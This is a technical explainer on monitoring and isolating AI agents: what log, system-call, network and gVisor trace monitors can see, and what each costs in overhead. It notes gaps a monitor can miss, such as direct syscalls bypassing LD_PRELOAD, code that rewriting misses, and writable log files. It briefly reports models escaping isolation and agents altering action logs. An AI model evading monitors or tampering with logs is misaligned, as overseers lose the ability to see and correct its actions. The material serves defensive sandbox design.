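# Observability and overhead in sandboxes for AI agents

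## What a monitor can see of an AI agent, and what watching costs

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act on a computer. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command shell, a file editor or a web search. The model replies with text that names a tool and its arguments. The program runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This loop repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the program reaches its limit on rounds. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) presents this loop as an algorithm for a family of personal assistants that work on the user's own machine. Coding agents follow the same pattern.

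The model chooses each command during the task, so nobody can review the commands beforehand. Operators tend to run the tools in a sandbox, which limits the files, network addresses and resources available to programs the agent starts. The sandbox may be a container (a group of programs with a restricted view of a shared operating system) or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Many operators also attach a monitor, which is any component that records or evaluates what the agent's programs do. Observability is how much of that activity reaches the monitor. Overhead is the extra time, processor use or memory that isolation and monitoring add to the same workload. Both depend on where the monitor runs and whether the agent's program has to pause for it.

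OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models the company was testing escaped environments meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised another company's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents had modified some of the action logs they could access, although the investigators did not see them alter the source of the transcripts.

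### One step from five vantage points

Suppose a user wants last month's sales figures posted on the company's internal website, and the model outputs the shell command `python report.py`. The agent program starts a shell, and the shell starts Python. The script reads a spreadsheet and a configuration file that contains an access key, then sends an encrypted request to the web server.

The agent program keeps the most readable record, the tool-call log, which holds the command, the time and any text the command printed. The agent program hands over the command and then waits for output, so the two files do not appear in the log unless the script prints their names. The log can omit a great deal this way. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, measured coding agents in containers and found that one of their two models spent 98.8% of its tool time in the shell tool. Peak memory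 for shell calls varied by a factor of 13.7, depending on the command. In such a case, a log entry with only the tool's name is almost useless, and even the full command identifies only the program that started first.

The next level down is that of system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to open a file, start a program or send data. A monitor at this level can register the start of the shell and of Python, the opening of both files, the connection to the server and the number of bytes sent. Pirch and colleagues point out that on Unix-like systems almost any attempt to read stored data goes through a single call, `read`. The exception is memory mapping, where the program asks the kernel once to make a file appear in its memory and then reads it like any other memory. The monitor registers the mapping but not which parts of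 the file the program used. Pure computation leaves no trace at this level. The monitor sees the request to the web server only as ciphertext, because a library inside the script's own process encrypts it first.

A monitor on the network can see little of the step beyond a connection to an address, its time, and the volume of data in each direction. The operator can recover the content by routing traffic through a proxy that decrypts and re-encrypts it. The network may still be the best place to check an agent that works in a web browser. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes ceLLMate, which confines browser agents at the level of web requests, on the argument that any action that changes something on a site must eventually reach the site's servers as a request. This argument does not apply to `report.py`, which could delete the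 spreadsheet without using the network.

The Python process holds the plain text of the request in memory, along with the access key and the rows of the spreadsheet. A monitor with access to that memory can in principle read all of it, but only as bytes. To find the rows, it needs a description of how this version of Python lays out its objects, and it has to read them before the program overwrites them. The semantic gap is the usual name for this difference between what a monitor records (calls, bytes) and what the record means (objects, purposes).

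None of these records shows why the agent ran the script. Any evidence of the reason is in the text the model received, its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning that many models write before they answer) and its activations (the numbers the network computes to produce each word). The model often runs on another company's servers, so the sandbox operator gets only as much of this as the provider returns. OpenAI has its own models' chains of thought, and after the July incident its staff reviewed them together with the actions and final outputs. They used the investigation's findings to improve the monitor's detection of the behaviours involved, but a monitor has no such findings to draw on the first time a behaviour occurs. The evidence from the model can also be incomplete. A model may ask to run `report.py` without having read the script, and then nothing in its state points to the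 configuration file.

### Coverage, content, meaning and the safety of the record

Visibility has several aspects, and a design can do well on one and badly on another. One is coverage, the share of relevant events that reach the monitor. Pirch and colleagues had trouble with coverage when they built a monitor to judge the outcome of test attacks on four agents. They used eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel whenever chosen events occur, and attached these programs to the agent's process. When that process started another one, the monitor could miss what the new process did. Containers were a further problem because the agent asks a background service to start them, so they descend from that service instead of from the agent. The researchers solved both problems by following every call that creates a process and all commands related to Docker, the container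 system they used. This worked for every combination they tested. Without it, the record would have given no sign that events were missing.

Content is how much of an event's data the monitor obtains. A log entry that records only that Python sent 4,096 bytes to an address covers the event but contains none of its content. Copying the data from every read captures more content, but it takes time and storage and puts the access key in the log. Pirch and colleagues recommend selective logging and controlled access to the logs, because the logs may contain sensitive user data.

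Logs also differ in how well they show what an action means. Reading the configuration file is part of the job if the script needs the access key to log in to the company's website, but the same `read` call is the first half of a theft if the script sends the key somewhere else. A tool-call log usually shows meaning well, because it sits next to the user's request, but its coverage is weak. System-call logs roughly have good coverage and show little meaning, which is why some designs try to join the two records.

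The fourth part is whether the agent could alter the record. Most of the personal assistants that Pirch and colleagues surveyed write a simple log file that lacks the protection operating systems give their own logs, and malicious add-ons or tools can overwrite it. In the case study, an attack on the log files succeeded against three of the four agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw) and failed against Nanobot. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked once in up to three attempts, so the result shows that tampering is possible but gives little indication of how often it would work. They recommend giving write access only to the agent's runtime and using storage that is append-only or makes tampering evident. A record that the kernel keeps outside the sandbox is better still, as long as the agent's programs cannot take over the kernel.

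### Stopping the program, checking on the way, or recording on the side

Whether a monitor can also prevent an action depends on what happens during a system call. Processors run ordinary programs in user mode, where a program can compute and use its own memory but cannot directly access devices or other programs' memory. The kernel runs in kernel mode, without those restrictions. To open a file, a program puts the call's number and arguments into the processor's registers and executes a special instruction. The processor switches to kernel mode and continues at a fixed entry point in the kernel, which carries out the call and returns to the program. This happens on every system call, with or without a monitor, and it is fast. *SysComb* (2026), a paper on filtering system calls, gives an average of 166 nanoseconds for `getpid`, which does little more than return the program's process number.

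A context switch is a larger operation, in which the kernel stops one process, saves its state and loads another, normally with a different memory map. If the monitor is a separate process, each check requires a switch to the monitor and another back.

In monitoring, trapping means stopping the agent's program at an event and handing control to the monitor before the program continues. This is narrower than the usage in operating systems, where any entry into the kernel is often called a trap. The counterpart in virtual machines is the VM exit, a trap from the virtual machine to the hypervisor that runs it. Non-trapping monitoring observes or checks an event without this extra stop, though the program still enters the kernel on any system call.

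The most flexible arrangement is a trap to a supervisor, a monitor separate from the agent that decides whether an intercepted operation may proceed. Linux supports this through seccomp, its facility for filtering system calls. *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (2023) describes how the seccomp notifier blocks the calling program and passes the caller's identity, the system call number and the argument values to a user-mode process, which can consult a long list of rules or ask a person. Monitoring is synchronous because the program waits for the decision. The paper criticises the notifier for the overhead of context switches and for a race in which another thread changes the arguments in memory after the check but before the kernel uses them.

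An inline check, such as an ordinary seccomp filter, is a rule that the kernel applies on the path the call already takes. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017), which describes a debugging tool that had to intercept system calls quickly, lists what can follow from the filter's result: the kernel allows the call, makes it fail with an error code, kills the program, or triggers a trap to a tracer. Only the trap involves another process. Monitoring can therefore be both synchronous and non-trapping, because the filter can block a call before it takes effect without switching to another process.

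A seccomp filter receives the values in the registers. When a program opens a file, the register holds only the memory address of the file's name, so the filter can forbid opening files altogether but cannot tell a spreadsheet from a configuration file. Other checks further along the same path in the kernel can identify the file, but they cannot wait for a person to decide whether to allow access.

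Papers differ on how much overhead inline checks add. The 2017 paper calls the overhead of running a filter negligible, because the filter runs directly in the kernel as compiled code. *Draco*, by Skarlatos, Chen and colleagues, reports substantial overhead from seccomp and proposes caching the results of earlier checks. Both can be right, because *Draco* addresses long filters that check arguments as well as call numbers, and a short filter does much less work.

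An asynchronous monitor records events for later inspection, so it cannot block them. A small program in the kernel writes a record of each event into a buffer, the agent's program carries on, and a separate process reads the buffer later. The eBPF monitor of Pirch and colleagues worked along these lines. If the separate process finds something alarming, it can still kill the agent's program, but a request to a web server may already have been sent. Recording also slows the agent's program, which has to wait while each record is written. When events arrive faster than the separate process can handle them, the buffer fills up, and the monitor has to drop records or make the agent's program wait longer.

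### A model of the cost

Suppose that a task spends M seconds waiting for the model and L seconds on local work, and that the monitor intercepts n events at a cost of c seconds each. Monitoring then adds nc seconds, and

relative overhead = nc / (M + L).

The formula assumes that events come one after another and that monitoring does not change M or L. In an invented example, M = 60, L = 30 and n = 2 million.

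| Cost per event | Added time | Against the whole task | Against local work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 microseconds | 0.2 s | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 2 microseconds | 4 s | 4.4% | 13% |
| 20 microseconds | 40 s | 44% | 133% |

The three overheads per event have real counterparts. In *SysComb*'s measurements, `getpid` took 198 to 487 nanoseconds when the check ran wholly in the kernel or wholly in user mode, and 2,658 to 12,019 nanoseconds when the kernel had to intercept the call and hand it to a monitor in user mode. The native call takes 166 nanoseconds, so monitoring added about 0.03 to 0.3 microseconds in the first group and about 2.5 to 12 in the second. *The Endokernel* (2021) reports about 20 microseconds per call for interception with `ptrace`, the traditional Linux interface for debuggers, and 0.5 to 2 for a monitor inside the program's own process. Faster methods that run inside the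 process can be less secure, though. LD_PRELOAD, one of the fast methods in *SysComb*'s comparison, substitutes library functions, so a program can bypass it by issuing the system-call instruction itself.

These numbers come from different machines, and `getpid` is a deliberately harsh test because the call does almost nothing, so any added work looks large by comparison. Whole programs spend most of their time on other things, so an overhead figure means little without its workload. Rashidi read 39 papers on execution security from 2023 to 2026 and found that researchers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never compare them with one another on a shared benchmark.

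A designer can lower n as well as c. Suppose that in the example an inline filter takes 0.1 microseconds to check each of the 2 million calls and passes one in twenty to a supervisor, which takes 20 microseconds per call. Together they add 2.2 seconds, or 2.4% of the task. Sending every call to the supervisor would add 40 seconds.

M matters just as much, and it doesn't depend on the monitor. With M at 20 seconds instead of 60, the 4 added seconds in the middle row come to 8% of the task. Faster model inference has a similar effect. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) compared two systems with different graphics processors, and on one workload the model's share of the total time was about 88% on the slower system and 77% on the faster one. Monitoring overhead that is too small to notice next to today's waiting time may therefore become noticeable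 on better hardware.

### How much of a task is local work

Zheng and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of this split for coding agents in containers. They ran the agent program Claude Code on tasks from SWE-rebench, a collection of real software problems, with each task in its own container on a single machine with 24 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. The agent used GLM-4.7-Flash, running on a local graphics processor, for 111 tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5, running as a cloud service, for 33 of the same tasks, making 144 runs in all. The researchers sampled processor and memory use once a second and recorded when each tool call started and ended.

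The model's reasoning took 40–45% of the total time. The operating system's work on the agent's behalf took the other 55–60%, and most of that was start-up. Preparing the container and launching the agent program took 31–48% of the total time, while tool calls took 13–24%. Most of the start-up time went into adjusting file ownership in container images, which averaged 3.5 GB, and it excludes the time to download them. This start-up time results from the particular form of isolation used. A monitor attached to the agent's commands would have little to intercept during start-up, so the 55–60% figure overstates the L on which such a monitor acts.

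Excluding start-up, tool calls took on average 19.8% of the time with Haiku and 34.9% with GLM. A monitor that slowed all tool work by 10% would therefore have lengthened this part of the run by about 2% and 3.5% respectively. But the share of time spent on tool calls ranged from 0% to 86% across individual tasks, and at the top of that range the same monitor would have added about 8.6%.

Other measurements put the model's share higher. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that model inference took 71–98% of run time across its benchmarks, which differs only modestly from Zheng and colleagues' result once start-up is left out. No single ratio of M to L describes all agents. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) found that tool execution took 13–48% of total latency, depending on the dataset and the agent program. In *Not All AI Agents Are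 Equal* (2026), local execution made up 39% of latency for coding tasks and 62% for answering questions from a local document store, but only 10.5% for web search.

Zheng and colleagues timed each tool call from the model's request to the return of the result, so their figures include whatever the agent program does in between. *TraceLab* (2026) measured both this interval and the tool's own execution time for more than 250,000 tool calls by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of the 418.1 hours from request to result, 77.8 hours (18.6%) fell outside the tool's execution. For the tool that starts shell commands, it was 64.1 of 97.8 hours. The paper hypothesizes that shell commands more often had to wait for approval by a person or an automatic routine. If so, some of the time recorded as local work in a tool-call log is spent waiting for a synchronous monitor, and in the slowest cases that wait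 lasts several seconds per event, far longer than any context switch.

### What waiting does not give back

The 4.4% delay calculated so far is for one user waiting for one task, who might never notice it. When a provider runs many sandboxes on a machine, the processor works for one agent while another waits for its model, so the 60 seconds of waiting in the example no longer lower the percentage overhead. If the 30 seconds of local work and the 4 seconds of monitoring are all processor time, each task needs 34 processor-seconds instead of 30, and a machine with all its cores busy completes about 12% fewer tasks per hour.

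Delay and processor time also don't always rise together. A program that waits for a supervisor's answer may leave its core free for other programs, so some of the delay uses no processor time. An asynchronous monitor delays the program little, but it runs a second process that uses processor time to read and evaluate the records. Measuring task duration on an otherwise idle machine will miss almost all of that second process's processor time.

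How much this matters depends on which resource runs out first. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, it was memory. The agents used on average only 13.2% (Haiku) and 7.6% (GLM) of a single core, while their peak memory could reach 2 to 4 GB. Reserving the peak for each agent would limit the 128 GB machine to between 32 and 64 agents, with less than 36% of its processor capacity in use. Such a machine has processor time to spare for monitoring, so the monitor's memory use matters more. If a monitor used 50 MB per sandbox (an invented figure), 64 sandboxes would need an extra 3.2 GB. The limit of 32 to 64 agents is extrapolated from single runs, and it is cautious because the memory bursts last a second or two and would seldom all coincide. It is also specific to coding. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* measured average processor use of 86% for local document retrieval, against 22% for coding. When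 many requests ran at once, the same study found bottlenecks in processor, disk or memory, depending on the task.

Zheng and colleagues also built an inline controller for these memory bursts, which delays processes rather than allowing or refusing their actions. When a group of processes exceeds its memory limit, small eBPF programs in the kernel delay processes in that group so that a more important agent can finish first. They argue that a controller in user mode would react too late, because it takes tens of milliseconds to receive a signal, decide and respond. Although the bursts last one or two seconds, they measured memory growing at up to 3 GB per second, which is 90 MB in 30 milliseconds. They tested the controller by replaying the recorded memory use of three agents at 50 times the original speed, with less memory than the three needed together. The kernel killed one of the three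 processes without the controller, but all three finished with it, and the median delay for allocating memory rose by 0.3%. The controller was a prototype on a specially patched kernel, and they did not test it with live agents.

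## gVisor: every system call goes to a second kernel

Programs in an ordinary container send their system calls to the host's kernel. A filter can limit which calls they use, but a flaw in any remaining call can still give an attacker control of the whole machine. gVisor, which Google released as open source in 2018, puts a second kernel between the programs and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that carries out the sandboxed programs' system calls itself and uses the host kernel only when it needs something from the machine, such as the contents of a file. The sandboxed programs run unmodified. Google designed gVisor for isolation, but it also suits monitoring because a system call that bypassed the second kernel would not work.

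Several agent platforms use gVisor. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks. Tencent chose gVisor partly because it works inside ordinary virtual machines, whereas the lightweight virtual machines it considered need direct access to a physical server. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, a project for running agents on clusters of machines, has a guide to gVisor. Northflank, a hosting company, says it uses gVisor for some workloads and lightweight virtual machines for those that need a hardware boundary. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (2026), Perot and Chen set up three personal assistants (OpenClaw, PicoClaw and Hermes Agent), each in a separate sandbox. They admit that the combination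 makes little practical sense, but it shows that gVisor can run such agents.

### The Sentry and the Gofer

The second kernel, called the Sentry, has its own process table, memory management, file systems, signal handling and network stack. It is written in Go, a language that rules out many memory errors. To the host, the Sentry is a process with very few rights. In the simplest example from gVisor's introduction for security researchers, a program calls `getpid`, and the Sentry returns the number from its own process table without calling the host kernel. When a program reads from a pipe that another program in the sandbox writes to, the Sentry may make a different call to the host, `futex`, which lets one thread sleep until another wakes it. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) found that gVisor then offered 211 of Linux's 319 system calls and needed only 55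 host calls to provide them.

Suppose `report.py`, the script from the earlier example, opens the spreadsheet, which is stored in a host directory that the operator has shared with the sandbox. gVisor intercepts the call, and the Sentry reads the file's name from Python's memory and looks it up in its own file system. The Sentry can finish the call alone for a file that exists only in the Sentry's memory, such as one in a temporary directory.

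The spreadsheet is on the host. In the version that Young and colleagues examined, the Sentry's own seccomp filter blocked it from calling `open`, which gVisor's engineers had identified as a common route of attack. The Sentry instead sent a request to the Gofer, a separate process with slightly more rights, which opened the file and passed back a handle. The Sentry then added the handle to its table of open files and gave Python a file number. It used the handle for later reads without going through the Gofer. gVisor's 2024 architecture documentation describes the same division of work. Each sandbox has its own Sentry and a separate Gofer for each container.

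### Three ways to intercept a call

gVisor has had three interchangeable methods of interception, which it calls platforms. gVisor (2020) lists what each must provide: separate memory for the sandboxed programs, a way to run them in it, and a way to return control to gVisor at events such as system calls and page faults. A page fault occurs when a program touches memory that the kernel has not yet connected to real storage.

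With `ptrace`, the former default, the Sentry attaches to the program like a debugger. Each system call enters the host kernel, which stops the program and switches to the Sentry. The Sentry reads the program's registers, handles the call, writes back the result and has the kernel resume the program. This takes two context switches and four crossings between user mode and kernel mode, plus more crossings to read and change the registers.

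The KVM platform uses Linux's built-in support for virtual machines. The sandboxed program runs in a virtual machine's user mode, and the Sentry acts as that machine's kernel. A system call switches the processor from the program to the Sentry and back without involving another host process. This still adds some overhead because the program and the Sentry use different memory maps. According to gVisor (2021), a post from the payments company Ant, the processor has to change the register that selects the map twice at every switch between user and kernel mode. To make a host call, the Sentry first has to leave the virtual machine through a VM exit, which is much slower.

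VM exits are even slower when the host is itself a virtual machine, as most rented cloud servers are. The outer hypervisor controls the hardware, so it receives exits from the inner machine first and then has to pass them to the inner hypervisor. Some hardware and cloud providers don't support this nesting.

*Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) introduced the third platform for this situation. Systrap installs a seccomp filter that catches every system call the program makes. The host kernel then sends a SIGSYS signal to the calling thread, which starts a handler that gVisor has placed in the program's own memory. The handler writes the request into memory shared with the Sentry and waits for the answer. According to gVisor's notes on Systrap, the Sentry also shares the handler's stack, where the host kernel saves the program's registers. Returning from the handler requires entering the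 host kernel again, so there are still four crossings between user and kernel mode. Systrap can save context switches, however, when a Sentry thread is already running on another core, because that thread can read the request from shared memory immediately.

The second part of Systrap also removes the crossings. On x86-64 processors, programs commonly load the call's number with a five-byte instruction immediately before the two-byte system-call instruction. When the handler finds this pattern, it notifies the Sentry, which can replace the seven bytes with a jump to a short routine that does the same work as the handler. The jump's target encodes the call's number. Later calls from that place reach the shared memory without a filter, a signal or an entry into the host kernel. The program still waits for the Sentry, so the Sentry can still refuse a call before it takes effect.

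| Platform | Path to the Sentry | Context switches per call | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ptrace` | Host kernel stops the program and wakes the Sentry | 2 | Slow on any machine |
| KVM | User mode to kernel mode inside a virtual machine | 0 | Host calls need a VM exit, which is slower when nested |
| Systrap, signal | Kernel filter, signal handler, shared memory | 0 if a Sentry thread is already running | Two entries into the host kernel |
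| Systrap, jump | Jump, shared memory | 0 if a Sentry thread is already running | Only for a known instruction pattern, and only on x86-64 in 2023 |

The table covers calls that the Sentry can handle by itself. gVisor's *Platform Guide* recommends KVM on physical servers and Systrap inside virtual machines. Systrap became the default in mid-2023, and gVisor no longer supports `ptrace`.

### What a jump gains and what it can miss

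Replacing system call instructions with jumps can save the microseconds that *SysComb* measured for passing a call from the kernel to a user-mode monitor, but it catches only the calls made from rewritten instructions.

Two research systems approach this problem differently. zpoline, published in 2023, rewrites only the two-byte system-call instruction, without relying on the instruction before it. An ordinary jump doesn't fit in two bytes, so zpoline substitutes a two-byte instruction that calls the address held in a register. That register already holds the system call's number, which is at most a few hundred, so the processor jumps to an address close to zero, where zpoline has placed its own code to intercept the call.

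zpoline searches the program for system-call instructions when it starts. It can miss code that appears later, for example in a library the program loads halfway through or in machine code that a JavaScript engine generates as it runs. Those calls go straight to the kernel, and the monitor has no record of them. This matters for coding agents, which routinely run such engines.

lazypoline, from 2024, closes this gap by using a trap to find the places to rewrite. A Linux feature called Syscall User Dispatch turns any call from code that has not yet been rewritten into a signal. lazypoline's handler processes that call and rewrites the instruction, so the next call from the same place takes the fast route. The trap provides the coverage, and the program pays for it roughly once per place instead of once per call.

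Systrap similarly combines instruction rewriting with a seccomp filter. If a program makes a system call in an unusual form, the filter catches it and the call just takes longer. The rewritten instructions are in the program's own memory, where hostile code may be able to restore the originals or generate new ones. Such code would escape a monitor that relies on rewriting alone, but Systrap's filter would still catch its calls.

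### What the second kernel costs

The most detailed breakdown of gVisor's overhead, by Young and colleagues, dates from 2019, before Systrap existed. On a server with two eight-core processors, they compared gVisor with runc, Docker's standard program for running containers on the host kernel. To separate the sources of delay, they built three versions of a simple call, `gettimeofday`. The call took 0.29 microseconds under runc. In gVisor on KVM, it took 0.63 microseconds when the Sentry handled it alone, 5.96 when the Sentry made a host call and 45.5 when the Sentry called the Gofer. The corresponding times on `ptrace` were 9.23, 9.71 and 51.1 microseconds.

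On `ptrace`, interception took most of the time, and a host call added only about half a microsecond. On KVM, interception was fast, but a host call added more than 5 microseconds because the Sentry had to leave the virtual machine. A request to the Gofer added over 40 microseconds on either platform.

| Operation | Slowdown in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Simple system call, KVM | 2.2 times |
| Memory allocation (against Linux without a container) | 2.5 times |
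| Large download | 2.8 times |
| Importing a Python module from a host directory | usually 2 to 4 times |
| Reading small files | 11 times |
| Opening and closing a file in the Sentry's memory | 12 times |
| Opening and closing a file on the host | 216 times |

gVisor's overhead varies with the platform and the type of system call, so the earlier model's single figure per event does not describe it well. In the invented 90-second task with 2 million calls, the extra 0.34 microseconds for a simple call on KVM would add 0.7 seconds, or 0.8%, while `ptrace` would add about 18 seconds, or 20%. But opening and closing a host file took 518 microseconds instead of 2.4, so 10,000 such operations would add more than 5 seconds, as much as 15 million simple calls on KVM. Young and colleagues found that importing Python modules from the Sentry's memory was 40% to 70% faster than importing them from a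 host directory, and sometimes faster than under runc.

These factors are out of date because gVisor has since changed both how it intercepts calls and how it handles files. Even the charts in gVisor's *Performance Guide* were mostly measured with `ptrace`, so they overstate the overhead of intercepting calls on the current platforms. The guide's explanation of where overhead occurs doesn't depend on the platform. Calculations run directly on the processor at full speed, and so do reads and writes of memory that the Sentry has already set up. Redis, a database that does little work per request, slows down heavily on small operations and much less on large ones. A web server also slows down heavily when serving small files.

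Bogomolov tested Systrap on four realistic workloads that cover much of what an agent might run. Converting video makes few system calls. Training machine-learning models on a CPU makes more, because the program has to fetch data, but it still spends most of its time calculating. Compiling a large C++ library and running Redis both make very many calls, the first to read and write files and the second to use the network. Coding agents compile programs, install packages and run tests, so their local work is probably closer to the compilation than to the video conversion.

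Ant's experience with ordinary business applications suggests that the total overhead can be small. According to gVisor's 2021 post, overhead was under 3% for one group that made up a quarter of the company's applications on gVisor, and some heavily optimised applications ran faster than under runc. Most of Ant's applications made fewer than 200,000 system calls per second. At that rate, an extra 0.34 microseconds per call would use about 7% of one core, so a lower overhead implies fewer calls or better tuning. Ant was using KVM and had engineers working on performance, and its applications were not agents.

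Starting a sandbox also takes time, which matters because Zheng and colleagues found that much of a coding task went into start-up. In the 2019 tests, creating and removing a container took 1.014 seconds with runc and 1.117 seconds with gVisor on KVM. An operator can also save a prepared sandbox and restore it later instead of starting a new one. The gVisor project reported in November 2026 that restoring a 2 GiB sandbox took 939 milliseconds from a slow disk, down from 5,106, and 71 milliseconds when the host already had the files in memory. Restoring could avoid some of the repeated preparation, but a different machine would need the files first.

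### When the second kernel behaves differently

The Sentry reimplements Linux, so programs that work on Linux can fail in it. Such failures matter more to Tencent than a small delay, because a test that fails due to the sandbox during reinforcement learning can count against a correct solution and train the model to avoid it.

Tan and colleagues ran 74,379 cases from ten collections of programming tasks under both runc and gVisor. The pass rate was 86.78% under runc and 85.18% under gVisor. After they fixed the problems they found, gVisor reached 86.91%. They conclude that replacing runc with gVisor barely reduces correctness. The improvement supports them, but the total combines differences that partly cancel out. By their percentages, gVisor still passed about 90 fewer cases than runc in three collections and about 186 more in four others. A sandbox has no obvious way to make programs more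 correct, so much of gVisor's lead probably comes from tests that pass or fail by chance. The comparison does not measure speed.

Some of the failures directly increased overhead. Every agent container ran `tmux`, a program that keeps terminal sessions open, and under gVisor it used 96.6% of a processor core while doing nothing useful. The Sentry was changing a field in the program's memory that Linux leaves unchanged, which made the program repeat the same call endlessly. After the fix, its processor use fell to zero. This error added far more overhead than intercepting the calls did, and a benchmark of calls that work correctly would not have found it.

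Slower system calls can also expose errors in programs. An Android project often failed under gVisor because one part of the build deleted a directory while another was still writing to it. It also failed in five of seven attempts under runc. Tan and colleagues concluded that gVisor's delays had made an existing timing error more likely. Any monitor that slows system calls could have the same effect, and the operator may then blame the agent for a failure caused by the monitoring.

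### What a monitor on the host loses

Under gVisor, a monitor that watches system calls from the host kernel keeps producing records, but they mostly describe the Sentry. When `report.py` requests its process number, the monitor records nothing. When the shell starts Python, the Sentry creates the process in its own table and loads the program itself. A filter normally blocks the Sentry from using the host calls for starting a program or opening a network connection, so a rule that looks for new shells or suspicious connections has nothing to match.

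Some sandbox activity is still visible from the host. In the setup Young and colleagues studied, opening the spreadsheet would appear on the host as a call by the Gofer, with no indication that Python had requested it. Network packets still leave through a virtual network device, so a network monitor can record addresses and volumes. The host can also measure the sandbox's total processor time and memory, but it can no longer link these events to the programs that caused them.

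The marketplace company Mercari ran into this with Falco, a tool that checks system calls against a set of rules and raises alerts. Hiroki Suezawa, a security engineer at Mercari, explained in an announcement by Sysdig, which created Falco, that gVisor's isolation had prevented Falco from monitoring the containers because Falco took its data from the host kernel. The eBPF monitor that Pirch and colleagues used would have the same problem if it ran on the host. A monitor can miss activity in this way even when it is working normally, so operators may mistake an absence of alerts for good behaviour.

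### Getting the record from the Sentry

As a kernel, the Sentry must keep track of information that the host has lost: which process started which, what files each has open, where those files are, and the arguments of every call. gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring* describes how to export this information. Trace points in the Sentry's code can send a record to a separate process outside the sandbox when an event occurs. They exist for all system calls and for some other events, such as the start of a container. One such process can serve all the sandboxes on a machine.

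gVisor's developer documentation, in a copy from May 2024, lists 973 trace points, many of them in pairs for the beginning and end of the same call. Every system call has a basic version that gives only its number and six raw arguments. Many also have a detailed version, in which the record for opening a file contains the path as text. The documentation's example is a shell that starts `sleep 5`. The detailed record shows the program's path, `/bin/sleep`, and its argument, 5. The basic record of the waiting call that follows contains only the number 35 and two memory addresses.

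The operator chooses which trace points to collect and which fields to include, such as process names, user identities, working directories, times, and the data that programs read and write. With the right settings, a monitor could follow `report.py` from the shell to both files and then to the connection. It could also copy the contents of the spreadsheet, but it would then copy the access key too. The web request would still be encrypted.

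gVisor's instructions for Falco use this mechanism to restore what Mercari was missing. Falco generates a list of the trace points it needs, and gVisor connects to Falco before the application starts. The timing matters, since a trace that begins later misses whatever the agent has already done. Upwind, another security company, also documents a separate trace configuration for gVisor. An operator who changes sandboxes therefore has to change the monitor's source of data, and any rule that relied on a field the trace does not provide needs attention too.

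This export is asynchronous, and the external monitor can't veto a call. According to gVisor's description of the protocol, the monitor writes to the connection only once, when the two sides first make contact, and then only reads. When the feature appeared, gVisor (2022) made the monitor sound like a supervisor by writing that it "decides what actions are allowed". The Sentry itself can refuse a call, for instance when a program requests a file outside the directories the operator has shared. The Sentry would need a different mechanism from these trace points to apply a more detailed policy about an agent's purpose.

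The operator's settings determine whether a slow monitor delays the program or misses records. If the monitor stops responding, the Sentry retries a set number of times and then drops the record. The wait doubles after each failure, up to a limit that the operator sets. Ten waits starting at 1 millisecond would add up to about a second for one event if the limit didn't shorten any of them. The documentation warns that many retries can significantly delay the program. The Sentry counts the records it drops and sends the number to the monitor, so this kind of gap is visible.

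Superuser, an online magazine about open infrastructure, reported on a panel in April 2026 at which Zvonko Kaiser of NVIDIA doubted that a sandboxed agent could be relied on to report truthfully what it was doing. Janet Kuo of Google argued for logging that is completely separate from the agent. gVisor's trace comes from outside the agent's programs, so they can't edit it as they might edit a log file. But it comes from the Sentry, which handles every request those programs make and is the first thing an attacker would try to exploit. gVisor's protocol description says that an attacker may have taken over the Sentry and that monitors should never trust what it sends, since a compromised Sentry could omit or invent events. The attacker still couldn't control the monitor or the records it has already received without also breaking out to the host.

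### What the Sentry does not observe

The Sentry intercepts only system calls and page faults, so like any system call monitor, it cannot observe pure computation. Attacks that infer secrets from processor cache timing need little beyond ordinary instructions, and gVisor relies on the host and the hardware to protect against them.

When a program maps a file into memory, the Sentry handles the mapping request and may also handle a page fault when the program first accesses part of the file. The fault reveals at most which block of the file, typically 4 kilobytes long, the program accessed. Later reads of the same block leave no record.

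The same applies to graphics processors. A program typically sets one up through `ioctl`, a general-purpose system call whose meaning depends on the device. The Sentry can intercept that call, but its raw arguments are hard to interpret without knowing the driver's private data formats. The driver's library then commonly writes commands into memory shared with the device, without making a system call for each one. A trace can therefore show that an agent's program opened the graphics processor and reserved memory on it, but not whether the program used it to train a small model, crack passwords or do something else.

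## Sandlock: the kernel settles most calls, a supervisor the rest

Under gVisor, every system call goes to the Sentry, even when no policy would refuse it. Sandlock lets the host kernel handle most calls and sends only a few kinds to a supervisor. Wang and Zheng (2026) designed it for a developer's workstation, which holds source code and login keys. An agent there runs many short commands, and the developer often has no administrator rights.

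Sandlock makes each decision at the earliest point where it can be made reliably. An operator knows beforehand which directories the agent's programs may read, so Sandlock turns that decision into a kernel rule. Nobody knows beforehand which address a generated script will contact or which arguments it will pass to another program, so the supervisor makes those decisions while the call waits. If neither the kernel rules nor the supervisor can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the call.

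### The rules inside the kernel

Most of the fixed rules use Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program restrict itself without administrator rights. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) explains that a file rule names a directory and lists the actions allowed on everything below it, and a network rule does the same for a port. Any process the program starts later inherits the restrictions, and a process can add restrictions but not remove them.

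A seccomp filter handles system calls that Landlock does not control. It blocks some, marks others for the supervisor and allows the rest. Sandlock will not start on Linux kernels older than 6.12, because their version of Landlock lacks some of the rules Sandlock relies on.

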